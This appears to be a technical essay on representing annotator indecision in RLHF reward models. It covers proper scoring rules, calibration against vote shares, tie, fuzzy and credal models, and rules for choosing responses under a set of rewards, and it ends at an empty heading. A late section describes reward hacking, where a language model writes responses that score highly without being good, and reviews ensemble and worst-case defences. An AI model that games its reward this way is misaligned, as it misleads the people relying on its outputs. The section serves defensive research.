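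Ten annotators together are not a single agent, and combining them into one can override preferences they all share. Suppose a response contains a tip. One annotator thinks the tip is 90% likely to be right but worth only 0.1 if it is. Another thinks it is 10% likely to be right but worth 0.9 if it is. Both give the tip an expected value of 0.09, so both would rather have a friendly sentence that they value at 0.15. If a developer averages their probabilities and their values separately, the tip is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and ranks above the sentence. Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that other compromises have the same problem. When two people differ in both probabilities and values, no single probability assignment paired with a single set of values preserves all their shared preferences, except the pair that one of them already holds.

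The reward model produces scores or probabilities but doesn't bet on them, so nobody can exploit a range stored in a file. The range may still be inaccurate if it doesn't match people's answers well.

The arguments about sure gains and money pumps matter most for the trained language model, because it acts. They apply only when it makes a sequence of choices. An agent that edits a document over hundreds of steps can trade A+ for B and then B for A, but a chatbot that writes one reply and never revises it cannot. A developer therefore needs a coherent rule for how the model acts on indecision, and can provide one without changing the annotator's recorded judgments.

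### Whether precision is only postponed

A more practical objection is that training has to rank the responses eventually, so keeping a range only delays choosing a number. At the optimum of the standard training objective, the odds of A over B change by a factor of e^(gap/τ), where the gap is the difference in reward. Solving for the gap gives an exact number for any trained model, whatever method its developer used.

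This is true even when the developer trains on a range. Suppose again that A scores 3 for accuracy and 1 for kindness, B scores 1 and 3, and the weight on accuracy lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The developer trains for the highest reward under the least favourable weight, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. If A and B are the only possible answers, the trained model writes each half the time, because its expected reward is then 2 whatever the weight. Ordinary training with one particular weight would produce exactly the same model.

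That weight is an exact number, but nobody could have found it by questioning the annotator, because it depends on the original model. If the original model wrote A and B equally often, the weight is 0.5. If it wrote A nine times as often as B, the reward gap has to cancel those odds. With τ = 0.1, the gap is −0.1 × ln 9 = −0.22, which corresponds to a weight of 0.445.

When a developer picks one finished response instead, the choice may be one that no exact weight would lead to. Suppose a compromise answer, C, scores 1.9 on both criteria. C then scores 1.9 at every weight, while A and B each score 1.6 at its least favourable weight, so a cautious developer who compares worst cases picks C. No single weight would select C, because at any weight either A or B scores at least 2.

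Waiting also lets the developer use information the annotators didn't have. A user who asks for blunt feedback has mostly decided how to weigh accuracy against kindness in that conversation. If the reward model learned only a probability of 0.6 from half votes, it can't recover the range of weights that this request would have narrowed.

The objection does succeed against developers who collect ranges and then train on the midpoints, because they do extra work to get an exact number they could have chosen at the start.

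### Ties and coherence

A tie model does well on all these tests. For the ten annotators, its probabilities of 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for a tie add up to 1, so a Dutch book can't be made against them. Exact probabilities stay exact after learning, so they can't dilate. The underlying scores rank every response, so an agent that follows them can't be money-pumped, which is an advantage if the language model will make long sequences of decisions.

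A reward model can be coherent without describing anyone's judgement, because coherence concerns only how the scores fit together. A model that gives every response the same score is coherent, and so is one that always prefers the longer answer. If an annotator prefers A+ to A but can't rank B against either, a single score still has to put B below A+, above A or both. The tie model therefore avoids the money pump by assigning the annotator a preference they don't have.

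Giving each response a single score is also safe only if the agent follows the scores. If a team treats a likely tie as permission to replace one response with another, a series of replacements can end with a response that is clearly worse than the first. The same can happen with Luce's row of coffee cups, where neighbouring cups taste the same but the last is clearly worse than the first.

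## Checking whether the stated uncertainty is right

A model's probabilities can be coherent and still badly wrong about what people prefer, so a developer has to compare them with answers the model was not trained on. Statisticians have good tools for checking exact probabilities, but ranges of probabilities are much harder to check.

### Scores for exact probabilities

A scoring rule gives each prediction a penalty that depends on what happened. The rule is proper if people who want the lowest expected penalty can do no better than state the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other number does worse. The log-loss that trains reward models is strictly proper. So is the Brier score, the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 if the annotator chose A, 0 if B). The plain absolute difference is not proper, as the expected penalties show when 60% of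 annotators prefer A:

| Prediction | Log-loss | Brier score | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.778 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 1 | Infinite | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Grading by absolute difference would favour a model that is certain of A. The uncertainty score Pan and colleagues used for FGD-Align has the opposite fault, because a model gets the maximum score by answering 0.5 every time.

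*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) splits the expected penalty into a part that no model can remove and a part that comes from the model's imperfect knowledge. In the Brier column, the first part is 0.24, and predicting 0.8 adds 0.04, the square of the error. A Brier score of 0.24 can therefore come from a perfect model on pairs that divide people, or from a poor model on pairs where nearly everyone agrees.

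A model is calibrated if annotators choose A in 60% of the pairs where it predicts 0.6, and likewise for every other prediction. To measure the expected calibration error, a developer sorts the predictions into bins and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the observed share in each bin, giving larger bins more weight. If a dataset lists responses in random order, a model that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between responses, which shows in its log-loss of 0.693.

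### Why the majority label misleads

Many datasets keep only the majority's choice. If 60% of people prefer A, a majority of three annotators picks A 65% of the time, a majority of five 68%, and a majority of 51 about 93%. Adding annotators but keeping only the majority's choice therefore makes the labels a worse guide to the share of people who prefer A.

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a correction can appear to improve calibration when checked only against majority labels, even though it makes calibration worse against the annotators' actual split. They built a small dataset with three clusters of points. In the middle cluster, 70% of annotators would choose one label and 30% another, so the majority label was always the same. They applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a trained model's raw scores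 by one number fitted on held-out data. Calibration error fell from 3.25% to 1.11% against the majority labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% against labels drawn from the annotators' actual shares, because the correction had made the model more confident.

Tao and colleagues found that fitting the correction to one annotation per example worked as well as fitting it to the full distribution on all four of their benchmarks. This makes sense because log-loss on randomly drawn single votes has the same expected value as log-loss against the vote shares. Preference data with one vote per pair can therefore be used to check calibration, as long as nobody has filtered out the disputed pairs. However, none of the four benchmarks contains preferences between responses, and two use simulated annotators.

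Accuracy against the majority label has a similar weakness. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, studied 9,553 comments that five people had graded for the severity of cyberbullying. All five agreed on only 4.1%. Models with similar accuracy against the majority label differed greatly in how well they matched the distribution of the annotators' grades. Adjusting a trained model's probabilities gave most of the improvement that retraining on those distributions would have given. Reward-model benchmarks usually measure accuracy on pairs with one winner and one loser, so they can miss the same differences.

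### Three sources of the same 0.6

A prediction of 0.6 can reflect a spread of opinion, indecision within each annotator or the model's lack of data.

| Source | What lies behind the 0.6 | How it shows up |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion | Six people firmly prefer A and four firmly prefer B | The same people give the same answers again |
| Indecision | Each person is torn and picks A six times in ten | People reverse their own answers or say they can't decide |
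| Lack of data | The model has seen few pairs like this one | Models trained on different samples disagree |

Machine-learning researchers usually distinguish only two kinds of uncertainty, aleatoric (randomness in the outcome itself) and epistemic (the learner's lack of knowledge). An annotator's indecision is hard to classify as either. An annotator who doesn't know whether B's claim is true lacks knowledge, but for the reward model this just adds randomness to the votes.

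Repeated questions can separate indecision from a spread of opinion. Let p(i) be the probability that annotator i picks A when asked, and let p be the average over annotators. Then

p(1 − p) = variance of p(i) between annotators + average of p(i)(1 − p(i)).

If a randomly chosen annotator picks A with probability p = 0.6, the variance of the vote is p(1 − p) = 0.24. If six people in ten firmly prefer A and four firmly prefer B, all of this variance is between annotators. If every person would pick A 60% of the time, all of it is within annotators. One vote per person is enough to estimate only the total, but asking each person the same question twice separates the two parts. If annotator i picks A with probability p(i), their two answers differ with probability 2p(i)(1 − p(i)), so the average variance within annotators is half the rate at which answers change. If 20% of answers change, the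 variance within annotators is 0.10, which leaves 0.14 between them. People who remember their first answer will tend to repeat it, so this method probably underestimates indecision.

Lack of data is just as easy to confuse with indecision. If ten annotators all choose a side and split six to four, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10) = 0.155, which gives a 95% range from about 0.30 to 0.90. That is wider than the range from 0.4 to 0.8 that four undecided annotators leave open. The sampling range shrinks to a width of 0.4 with about 23 votes and 0.1 with about 370. The range from undecided answers does not narrow when more votes arrive in the same proportions. If a reward model outputs only one uncertainty figure, a developer cannot tell from it whether to ask more people or ask a better question.

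### How confidently reward models choose

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often annotators disagree and whether reward models detect this. It used individual votes from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where three to five people judged each pair. It counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless everyone had at most a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

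The researchers then looked for the causes of disagreement in samples of these pairs. A pair could have more than one cause. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and formatting in 20% and 32%. In each sample, about a fifth of the pairs had a prompt that people could reasonably interpret in different ways. Errors in the responses were a cause in only 14% and 24%. Most of this disagreement is a matter of taste or interpretation, so fact-checking would not remove it.

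Next, they trained Bradley-Terry models with 8 billion parameters on either the majority label or every vote. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to the response it scored higher.

| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Agreed tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
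| Diverging | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Training on every vote made the models less confident overall, but they remained nearly as confident on diverging pairs as on agreed ones. On MultiPref, a language-model judge also named a winner about as often in both kinds of pair, in 74% of diverging pairs and 73% of agreed ones.

A small reward gap is a poor sign that people disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a model's output is more uncertain for a random pair of responses that annotators disagreed on than for a random pair they agreed on. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

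Their alternative gives each response a normal distribution of rewards instead of a single reward. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Two pairs with the same average difference of zero can then look very different:

| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference, either way | Significant preference, either way |
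|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 20% | 35% | 45% |

A narrow spread describes a pair that most people find equal, and a wide one describes a pair that splits them into opposing camps, whereas a point preference of 0.5 could describe either. With this model, the AUROC rose to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy. A model that predicted the distribution of ratings from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These scores are improvements, but they are still much closer to guessing than to reliable detection. The spread also can't show whether people disagree with each other or with themselves, because each annotator judged a pair only once.

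### Ensembles that match the votes

A set of reward functions can represent a divided population more directly. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues call such a set pairwise calibrated if, for each pair of responses A and B, the share of functions that score A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer A. If 60% of annotators prefer A, three of five equally weighted functions should score A higher. The error is the squared difference between the two shares, averaged over pairs.

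They prove that an ensemble needs only on the order of 1/ε reward functions to reach an average error of ε, though finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general. In practice, they train the reward models one at a time, each on the errors left by the earlier ones. On four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, ensembles of two to four models already had a lower error on held-out prompts than any single reward function could achieve, and the improvement levelled off at about six models.

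That limit for a single function is easy to beat because it treats the function as predicting that every vote will go to the response it ranks higher. On a pair split 60 to 40, the function's error is at least 0.4² = 0.16, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict 0.6 and have no error. The experiment shows that a few rankings describe a divided population better than one ranking does, but not that an ensemble predicts votes better than a single well-calibrated probability for each pair.

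Halpern and colleagues also prove that with n annotators per pair, even a perfect ensemble has an expected measured error of p(1 − p)/n on a pair with true share p. With four annotators and a share of 0.6, that is 0.06. Their theory assumes that every annotator has a strict preference, so it doesn't cover annotators who can't decide. Infinitely many mixtures of opinions can produce the same shares, so a calibrated ensemble need not resemble any real group of people.

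### Models that attach a spread to each reward

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Its reward model outputs a mean and a spread for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. The spread is meant to capture variation in people's preferences, while disagreement among three such models is meant to capture the models' lack of knowledge. The reward model scored 89.9 on RewardBench, compared with 84.4 for the model it was built on. Most of that gain came from the additional training, since a version without spreads scored 88.3.

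The loss behind the best-scoring version gives it no reason to learn the right spread. Training draws a reward r = μ + αs, where μ is the mean, s the spread and α a standard normal variable, and then penalises (r − R)², where R is the human rating. Averaged over α, the penalty is

(μ − R)² + s².

The ratings don't affect the second term, so training pushes every spread towards zero however much people disagree. A version trained by maximum likelihood, in which the ratings do affect the spread, scored 87.6, slightly below the version with no spread. Benchmark accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model's spreads are right. Lou and colleagues report that predictions with low uncertainty were more reliable, which is useful for filtering but does not show that the spreads match people's disagreement.

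*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that predicts a distribution over ratings for each response. Training increases the probability that the chosen response has the higher rating. Comparisons alone can't determine which response has the largest spread, which is supposed to mark uncertain or disputed responses. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B and ratings run from 1 to 9. The model fits these votes perfectly if B always gets a 5 and A gets a 9 with probability 0.6 and a 1 otherwise. It fits them equally well if A always gets a 5 and B gets a 1 with probability 0.6 and a 9 otherwise, which would make B the disputed response instead of A.

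Comparisons with further responses narrow this down, as do the good, normal and bad quality labels that the developers add in a second version. But the loss also counts equal ratings as a failure, so training doesn't encourage the model to rate two equally good responses the same. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 68.5% accuracy on three benchmarks, against 66.2% for GPT-4o. With quality labels, it reached 68.9%.

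*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) makes both the features of a response and the weights on those features random. It treats randomness in the features as ambiguity in people's preferences and randomness in the weights as the model's lack of knowledge. But votes on a pair reveal only the overall probability that one response is preferred. A reward gap of exactly 1.25 and an uncertain gap with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 both give a probability of about 0.78. The division between the two kinds of uncertainty therefore depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The paper reports benefits in robustness and interpretability, but a model can have both without matching the annotators' indecision.

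Image classification offers a larger test of whether models are uncertain where people disagree. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared eight classifiers with human labels for everyday objects and facial expressions. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.55, and disagreement among the eight models predicted human disagreement only slightly better. For 50.4% of the object images and 33.5% of the faces, all eight models chose the same label even though people were divided.

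Those last two figures probably overstate the problem. About 51 people labelled each object image, and an image counted as divided if even one of them gave a different answer. If each person misclicked 1% of the time, 40% of clear images would count as divided. The correlations are better evidence because they reflect how much people disagreed. They are a decent reason to doubt that an ensemble of reward models will find the pairs that divide annotators. However, these classifiers learned from single labels, and training on all the votes might help.

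### Why ranges are hard to score

A natural way to extend the Brier score to a range of probabilities is to score the more favourable end, but a model can then avoid any penalty by always reporting the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the range is for the probability that an annotator picks A. If the annotator picks A, the penalty is the squared distance from the upper end to 1, and if they pick B, it is the square of the lower end. Both penalties are zero when the range runs from 0 to 1.

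*Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) shows what happens if the width of the range is added to the penalty. The range from 0.25 to 0.75 then gets a penalty of 0.56 whichever answer the annotator picks, and an exact 0.5 gets 0.25, so nobody should report that range. Giving the width less weight doesn't solve the problem. If only 0.3 times the width is added, someone who is certain that the probability is exactly 0.6 does best by reporting the range from 0.375 to 0.75 instead of 0.6.

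They prove that no continuous score with a single number as its penalty can be strictly proper for ranges. With two outcomes, the reason is fairly simple:

1. As an exact forecast rises from 0 to 1, its penalty if the annotator picks A falls continuously, and its penalty if they pick B rises.
2. For any range, find the exact forecast with the same penalty if the annotator picks A. (If there is none, comparing the range with a forecast of 0 or 1 leads to the same conclusion.)
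3. If the range has the lower penalty when the annotator picks B, someone who believes the exact number should report the range instead.
4. Otherwise the exact forecast is at least as good as the range in both cases, so someone who believes the range has no reason to report it.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general version of the theorem, which the same three statisticians published in 2012. They argue that one can't hold both that beliefs are rational because they are close to the truth and that rational beliefs may be imprecise. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) notes that other researchers consider the lack of a suitable score inherent to imprecision. For a developer, the result mainly means that no single leaderboard number can reward honest reporting of ranges.

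Seidenfeld and colleagues avoid the theorem by scoring the two ends separately and using the upper end only to break ties between forecasts on the lower end. The penalty for a lower end r is (1 − r)² if the annotator picks A and 1 + r² otherwise. Someone whose probabilities for A run from 0.4 to 0.8, and who minimises the worst expected penalty, will report r = 0.4. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies ways to elicit more general sets under three decision rules.

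This works for people who judge by the worst case, but ordinary training minimises the average penalty. The scores for both ends are strictly proper for exact probabilities, so if 60% of votes go to A, a reward model trained on them would move both ends to 0.6 and the range would disappear.

Replacing the range with a probability distribution over probabilities doesn't help either. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) concludes that no loss seems to reward a model for reporting such a distribution honestly. Suppose one model puts all its weight on a probability of 0.6, and another splits its weight equally between 0.4 and 0.8. Both give A a 0.6 chance of getting the next vote. A loss based on single votes therefore has the same expected value under both models for any given report, so it can't favor the honest report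 from both.

Collecting several votes on the same response pair helps distinguish the two models. The model that puts all its probability on 0.6 predicts that two annotators will disagree 48% of the time, while the other model predicts 40%. But if the other model is right, its log-loss is only 0.014 lower on average per pair of votes. With two votes per response pair, it would take nearly 600 response pairs for that difference to reach two standard errors.

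### What a developer can still check

The simplest test of a range is its coverage, which is how often it contains the share of people who choose A. Coverage is informative only alongside the range's width, because a range from 0 to 1 always contains that share.

The two kidney questions compared earlier provide a small example. Depending on how the undecided votes would have gone, the more popular patient's share could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.92 on the first question and from 0.77 to 0.97 on the second. In the group that had to choose, the shares were 0.90 and 0.83, so both fall within their ranges. Counting each undecided vote as half a vote for each patient gives predictions of 0.64 and 0.87. Putting a fixed margin around these predictions, with the same average width as the original ranges, would still miss the 0.90. Two questions prove very little, but the test is easy to repeat on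 response pairs.

Small numbers of votes complicate this check. If the true share of annotators who prefer a response is 0.4, a predicted range of 0.4 to 0.8 is correct, but the share among ten voters will fall outside it 38% of the time. A developer should simulate how often correct ranges would appear to fail before concluding that the model is wrong.

*On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022) proposes testing a set of models by checking whether some weighted average of their predictions is calibrated. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) lets the weights vary from one example to the next. This is more realistic for reward models, since one model might be right about code and another about personal advice. A good set must pass the test, but passing doesn't prove that a set is good, and a wide set passes more easily.

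Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, score a range of probabilities by the decisions it leads to. The user of the forecast picks the action whose worst expected loss is lowest, and the score is the resulting loss. Suppose a chatbot can show answer A, show answer B or ask the user a clarifying question. Showing the answer that the user likes less has a loss of 1, and asking has a loss of 0.55. If the predicted probability that the user prefers A ranges from 0.4 to 0.8, the worst expected loss is 0.6 for showing A and 0.8 for showing B, so the chatbot asks. With an exact probability, one of the two answers always has an expected loss of 0.5 or less, so the chatbot never asks. If the true share of users who prefer A is 0.4, a chatbot that shows A because of an exact prediction of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.6, compared with 0.55 for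 asking. If the true share is 0.6, showing A has an average loss of only 0.4.

This kind of score is proper but not strictly proper. If asking carried a loss of 0.45, an exact 0.5 would lead to the same action as the range and get the same score. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that, for any other range, there is some set of losses under which the correct range does better. A range is therefore most useful when a developer doesn't yet know what decisions the reward model will support. Fröhlich and Williamson also define a range as calibrated when the worst expected loss it implies matches the worst expected loss in the data. The forecast with the best score can fail this test, so both are worth reporting.

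### Comparing the three representations

A tie model, a fuzzy model and a credal model have different outputs, but all three should help predict what people will answer. A fair comparison could run as follows:

1. Collect 600 held-out pairs, a third of them small edits of one response and the rest unlike responses. Assign 20 annotators to each pair at random. Ten can answer "equally good" or "I can't say", and ten have to choose.
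2. Show 60 of the pairs to the same people again some days later, with the responses in reversed order. This makes 13,200 judgments in total.
3. Train all the models from the same starting point on the same votes. Include Bradley-Terry models that drop undecided answers or count them as half votes, and a fuzzy model that uses only the midpoints of its triangles.
4. Before looking at the held-out answers, write down how each output becomes a prediction.
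5. Resample whole annotators and whole prompts to estimate the error in each result, because answers from one person or about one prompt are not independent.

The fourth step matters most for fuzzy grades, since a grade of 0.5 doesn't say what share of people will be undecided. For the other two, the translation is straightforward:

| Held-out answers | Tie model | Fuzzy model | Credal model |
|---|---|---|---|
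| Share who are undecided | Probability of a tie | A rule that the developer fixes in advance | Width of the range |
| Share for A when people must choose | σ(reward gap) in Rao and Kupper's model | Centroid | Somewhere within the range |

On the ten annotators' votes, a credal set from 0.4 to 0.8 implies the same shares for A, B and undecided as the tie model, so answers on a form with an undecided option can't distinguish the two models. The forced choices can be used to tell them apart, because the tie model predicts one split between A and B, while the credal set allows many. The small edits can also be used, because in a model with a single score, a clear improvement to A must affect its comparison with B.

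The developer can compare log-loss on the undecided answers and on the forced choices, using the credal model's trained prediction where a single number is necessary. To compare coverage, the developer should give every exact model a fixed margin that makes its ranges as wide on average as the credal model's. If the credal model still covers more of the forced-choice shares, its widths contain information about which pairs are uncertain. The developer can use the repeated pairs to check whether a model's uncertainty is higher where people reverse their own answers or only where they disagree with others. A decision test with two or three plausible penalties for asking the user would show whether any of these differences matters in use.

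Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The closest experiments each cover part of it. Chen and colleagues compared two tie models with ordinary DPO, Pan and colleagues compared fuzzy triangles with their midpoints, and Zhang and colleagues compared single rewards with distributions that include a region for ties. These experiments used different data, labels and measures of success, so their results can't be combined into a ranking.

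## Training and choosing responses with a set of rewards

A set of reward functions can describe an undecided annotator well without determining which response a chatbot should give. Jon Williamson thinks this is a flaw, because someone who finds their options incomparable cannot decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that representing such incomparability is one of the reasons to use sets. That is a fair defence of sets as descriptions, but a chatbot still has to respond, so a developer who keeps a set also needs a rule for choosing a response.

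### Five rules for choosing

Suppose an annotator is torn between two reward functions, one that mostly values accuracy and one that mostly values kindness. A is still the accurate answer, B is the kind one, and C is a bland compromise.

| Response | Accuracy-minded reward | Kindness-minded reward | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
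| A with a clumsy extra sentence | 7 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The set also contains every weighted average of the two functions. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares the main rules for sets of probabilities, and they carry over to sets of rewards:

- Averaging picks the highest mean reward, which is a tie between A and B.
- Maximin, the worst-case rule, picks the response whose lowest reward is highest. That is C.
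- Interval dominance drops a response only if its highest reward is below another response's lowest. It drops nothing here, not even the clumsy version of A, because 7 is more than 4.
- Maximality drops a response if some other response beats it under every function in the set. It drops the clumsy version of A and keeps A, B and C.
- E-admissibility keeps only the responses that rank first under at least one function in the set. With a weight of w on the accuracy-minded function, A scores 2 + 6w and B scores 8 − 6w, so one of them always scores at least 5. C never ranks first, and the rule keeps A and B.

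The last three rules can leave several responses, though Troffaes notes that they leave fewer as the set shrinks. Maximin usually returns a single option even when the decision maker knows nothing. This is convenient for training, but a definite choice doesn't show that the evidence is good.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues discuss an example with the same structure as A, B and C in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. None of the three rules they compare (maximin, maximality and E-admissibility) exposes its user to a sure loss, so Dutch book arguments give no reason to prefer one over another. The argument for choosing C is that it never scores below 4, but A or B will turn out to be better however the annotator settles the conflict between accuracy and kindness. Levi's theory applies E-admissibility first and then compares the worst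 cases of the remaining options, so it would never select C. That order seems right for ordinary chatbot answers, but it is less attractive where a reward of 2 stands for serious harm.

### Worst cases need a common zero

When maximin is applied to reward models, its choice can depend on an arbitrary constant, a problem that doesn't arise with money. Comparisons identify only differences in reward, so a developer can add 10 to every accuracy-minded reward without changing any Bradley-Terry prediction. The scores become 18 and 2 for A, 12 and 8 for B, and 14 and 4 for C. The lowest scores are then 2, 8 and 4, so maximin picks B instead of C.

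Interval dominance has the same weakness, but averaging, maximality and E-admissibility do not, because the added 10 raises every response's reward equally. Anyone who trains on worst cases therefore has to put the reward functions on a common scale first. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) does this by assuming that the true rewards of the dataset's responses average zero for each prompt. This convention is reasonable, but the worst case depends on it.

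### A policy can mix responses

A language model can vary its answers. If it writes A half the time and B half the time, its expected reward is 5 under both functions, which is higher than C's under both. C is therefore no longer even maximal once mixtures count as options. Schervish and colleagues re-derive Walley's result that maximality and E-admissibility select the same options if the options include all mixtures and the set is closed.

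So it matters where a developer takes the minimum. Let y be a response, π the language model's policy and r a reward function in the set. The two objectives are

- minimum per response: the average over π of [min over r of r(y)], minus τ times the divergence from the original model
- minimum per policy: the min over r of [the average over π of r(y)], minus the same penalty.

The table shows the optimum of each when τ = 1 and the original model writes A, B and C equally often.

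| Minimum taken over | A | B | C | Expected reward under either function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each response | 11% | 11% | 79% | 4.2 |
| The policy's expected reward | 42% | 42% | 16% | 4.8 |

With τ = 0.1, the first policy would write C nearly always and the second almost never. In this symmetric example, training on the plain average gives the same result as the second row. The two results differ when the scores are lopsided. If the accuracy-minded reward for A were 12, averaging would favour A alone. Ignoring the penalty, the best worst-case policy would write A only 37.5% of the time, and its expected reward would be 5.75 under either function.

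*Provably avoiding over-optimization* takes the minimum reward for each response, whereas methods for serving different groups of people take the minimum of the policy's expected rewards. *MPO* (2025) describes one of these methods, MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a reward model for each kind of preference and then maximises the expected reward of whichever kind is served worst. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) does the same for subpopulations, with reward models that share a layer.

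Each user sees only one answer, so mixing can give some users a poor one even when the expected rewards are good. Someone who wanted kindness and got A received a 2, even if other users got B. If the developer wants a guarantee for every conversation, the minimum per response is the right objective, and C may be the right answer. The same applies to picking the best of many samples, since that method returns a single response.

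If the developer wants variety, ordinary training may fail to produce it. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a task with two competing reward functions, where the rewards cancelled out and the model learned nothing from ordinary policy-gradient training. The paper proposes scoring a group of sampled responses by its best member under each reward function. Two samples from an even mix of A and B then score 6.5 on average, compared with 5 for always writing A and 4 for always writing C. In the experiment, the model trained this way gave each kind of answer about half the time.

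### Why developers penalise uncertain rewards

Most work on sets of rewards aims to prevent reward hacking rather than to represent indecision. In reward hacking, a language model learns to write responses that score highly without being good. Liu, Shi and Sun stress that this can happen even when the reward model fits the preference data well, once training optimises against it. Typical results are repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated answers.

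If 100 responses have equal true quality and a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring response will be overrated by about 2.5 on average, because it is the one with the largest positive error. Averaging the scores of five such models reduces this to 1.1 if their errors are independent, but only to 2.3 if the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.8.

Coste and colleagues (2023), in "Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization", trained several reward models from different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores, which were taking the average, taking the worst score, and taking the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The last two greatly reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in "Helping or Herding?", found that ensembles helped more when their members also differed in pretraining, but that some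 hacks still earned high scores from every member. Fisch and colleagues (2024) avoided reinforcement learning and trained the language model directly to match a family of reward models, hoping that at least one of them would reasonably approximate people's preferences.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that these rules for combining scores are limits or approximations of one formula. If r is the uncertain reward of a response, its cautious value is

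−β ln E[e^(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the possible rewards. A large β gives the mean, and a β near zero gives the worst case. Stopping after the variance term gives the mean minus variance/(2β), which is the disagreement penalty.

If the two reward functions are equally likely, A and B each have a mean of 5 and a variance of 9. C is worth 4 at any β.

| β | A or B, full formula | A or B, variance penalty | Preferred |
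|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.56 | 4.55 | A or B |
| 1 | 2.69 | 0.50 | C |

The full formula switches to C when β falls below about 4.2. At β = 1, the variance penalty gives A a value of 0.5, although neither function scores it below 2. A developer who uses this penalty can therefore score a response below its worst case, usually without meaning to.

### Reward-robust training

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, tested a compromise between ordinary and worst-case training. Their objective is

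λ × (performance on a nominal reward) + (1 − λ) × (worst performance over the set).

Their reward model has five output heads on one shared base. Each head gives a mean and a standard deviation, and the nominal reward is the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for 800 steps at several values of λ and tested it on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic.

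| Setting | Gain in average accuracy over ordinary training, 200 steps | 800 steps |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.4 | 0.99% | 2.42% |
| λ = 0.6 | 1.40% | 2.03% |

Between steps 200 and 800, ordinary training made the model worse on some tasks, including a set of school mathematics problems. Training on the lowest score beat training on the highest on 12 of 16 benchmarks, although it was slower at first on some. Averaging the heads' scores gave results between the two, and also tended to make the model worse late in training.

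The gains are modest, and the benchmarks mostly have right answers. They show that caution preserved the model's abilities, but not how the model handles a pair like A and B, where the choice of λ could matter much more. If we take the function that favors accuracy as the nominal reward and ignore the penalty, the best policy at λ = 0.4 mixes A and B evenly, and the best policy at λ = 0.6 always produces A.

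Yan and colleagues' explanation is only partly convincing. They argue that taking the lowest score narrows the range of rewards, so that a bad reward model does less damage. In one test where they replaced every reward with random noise, the model deteriorated less when trained on the lowest of the random scores than on a single one. But the lowest of five standard normal scores has a standard deviation of 0.67, compared with 0.45 for their average, so by this argument averaging should be even safer. The method is also described inconsistently, since the formal objective takes the minimum over the policy's expected reward, while the analysis describes taking the lowest score for each response.

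### What newer work finds

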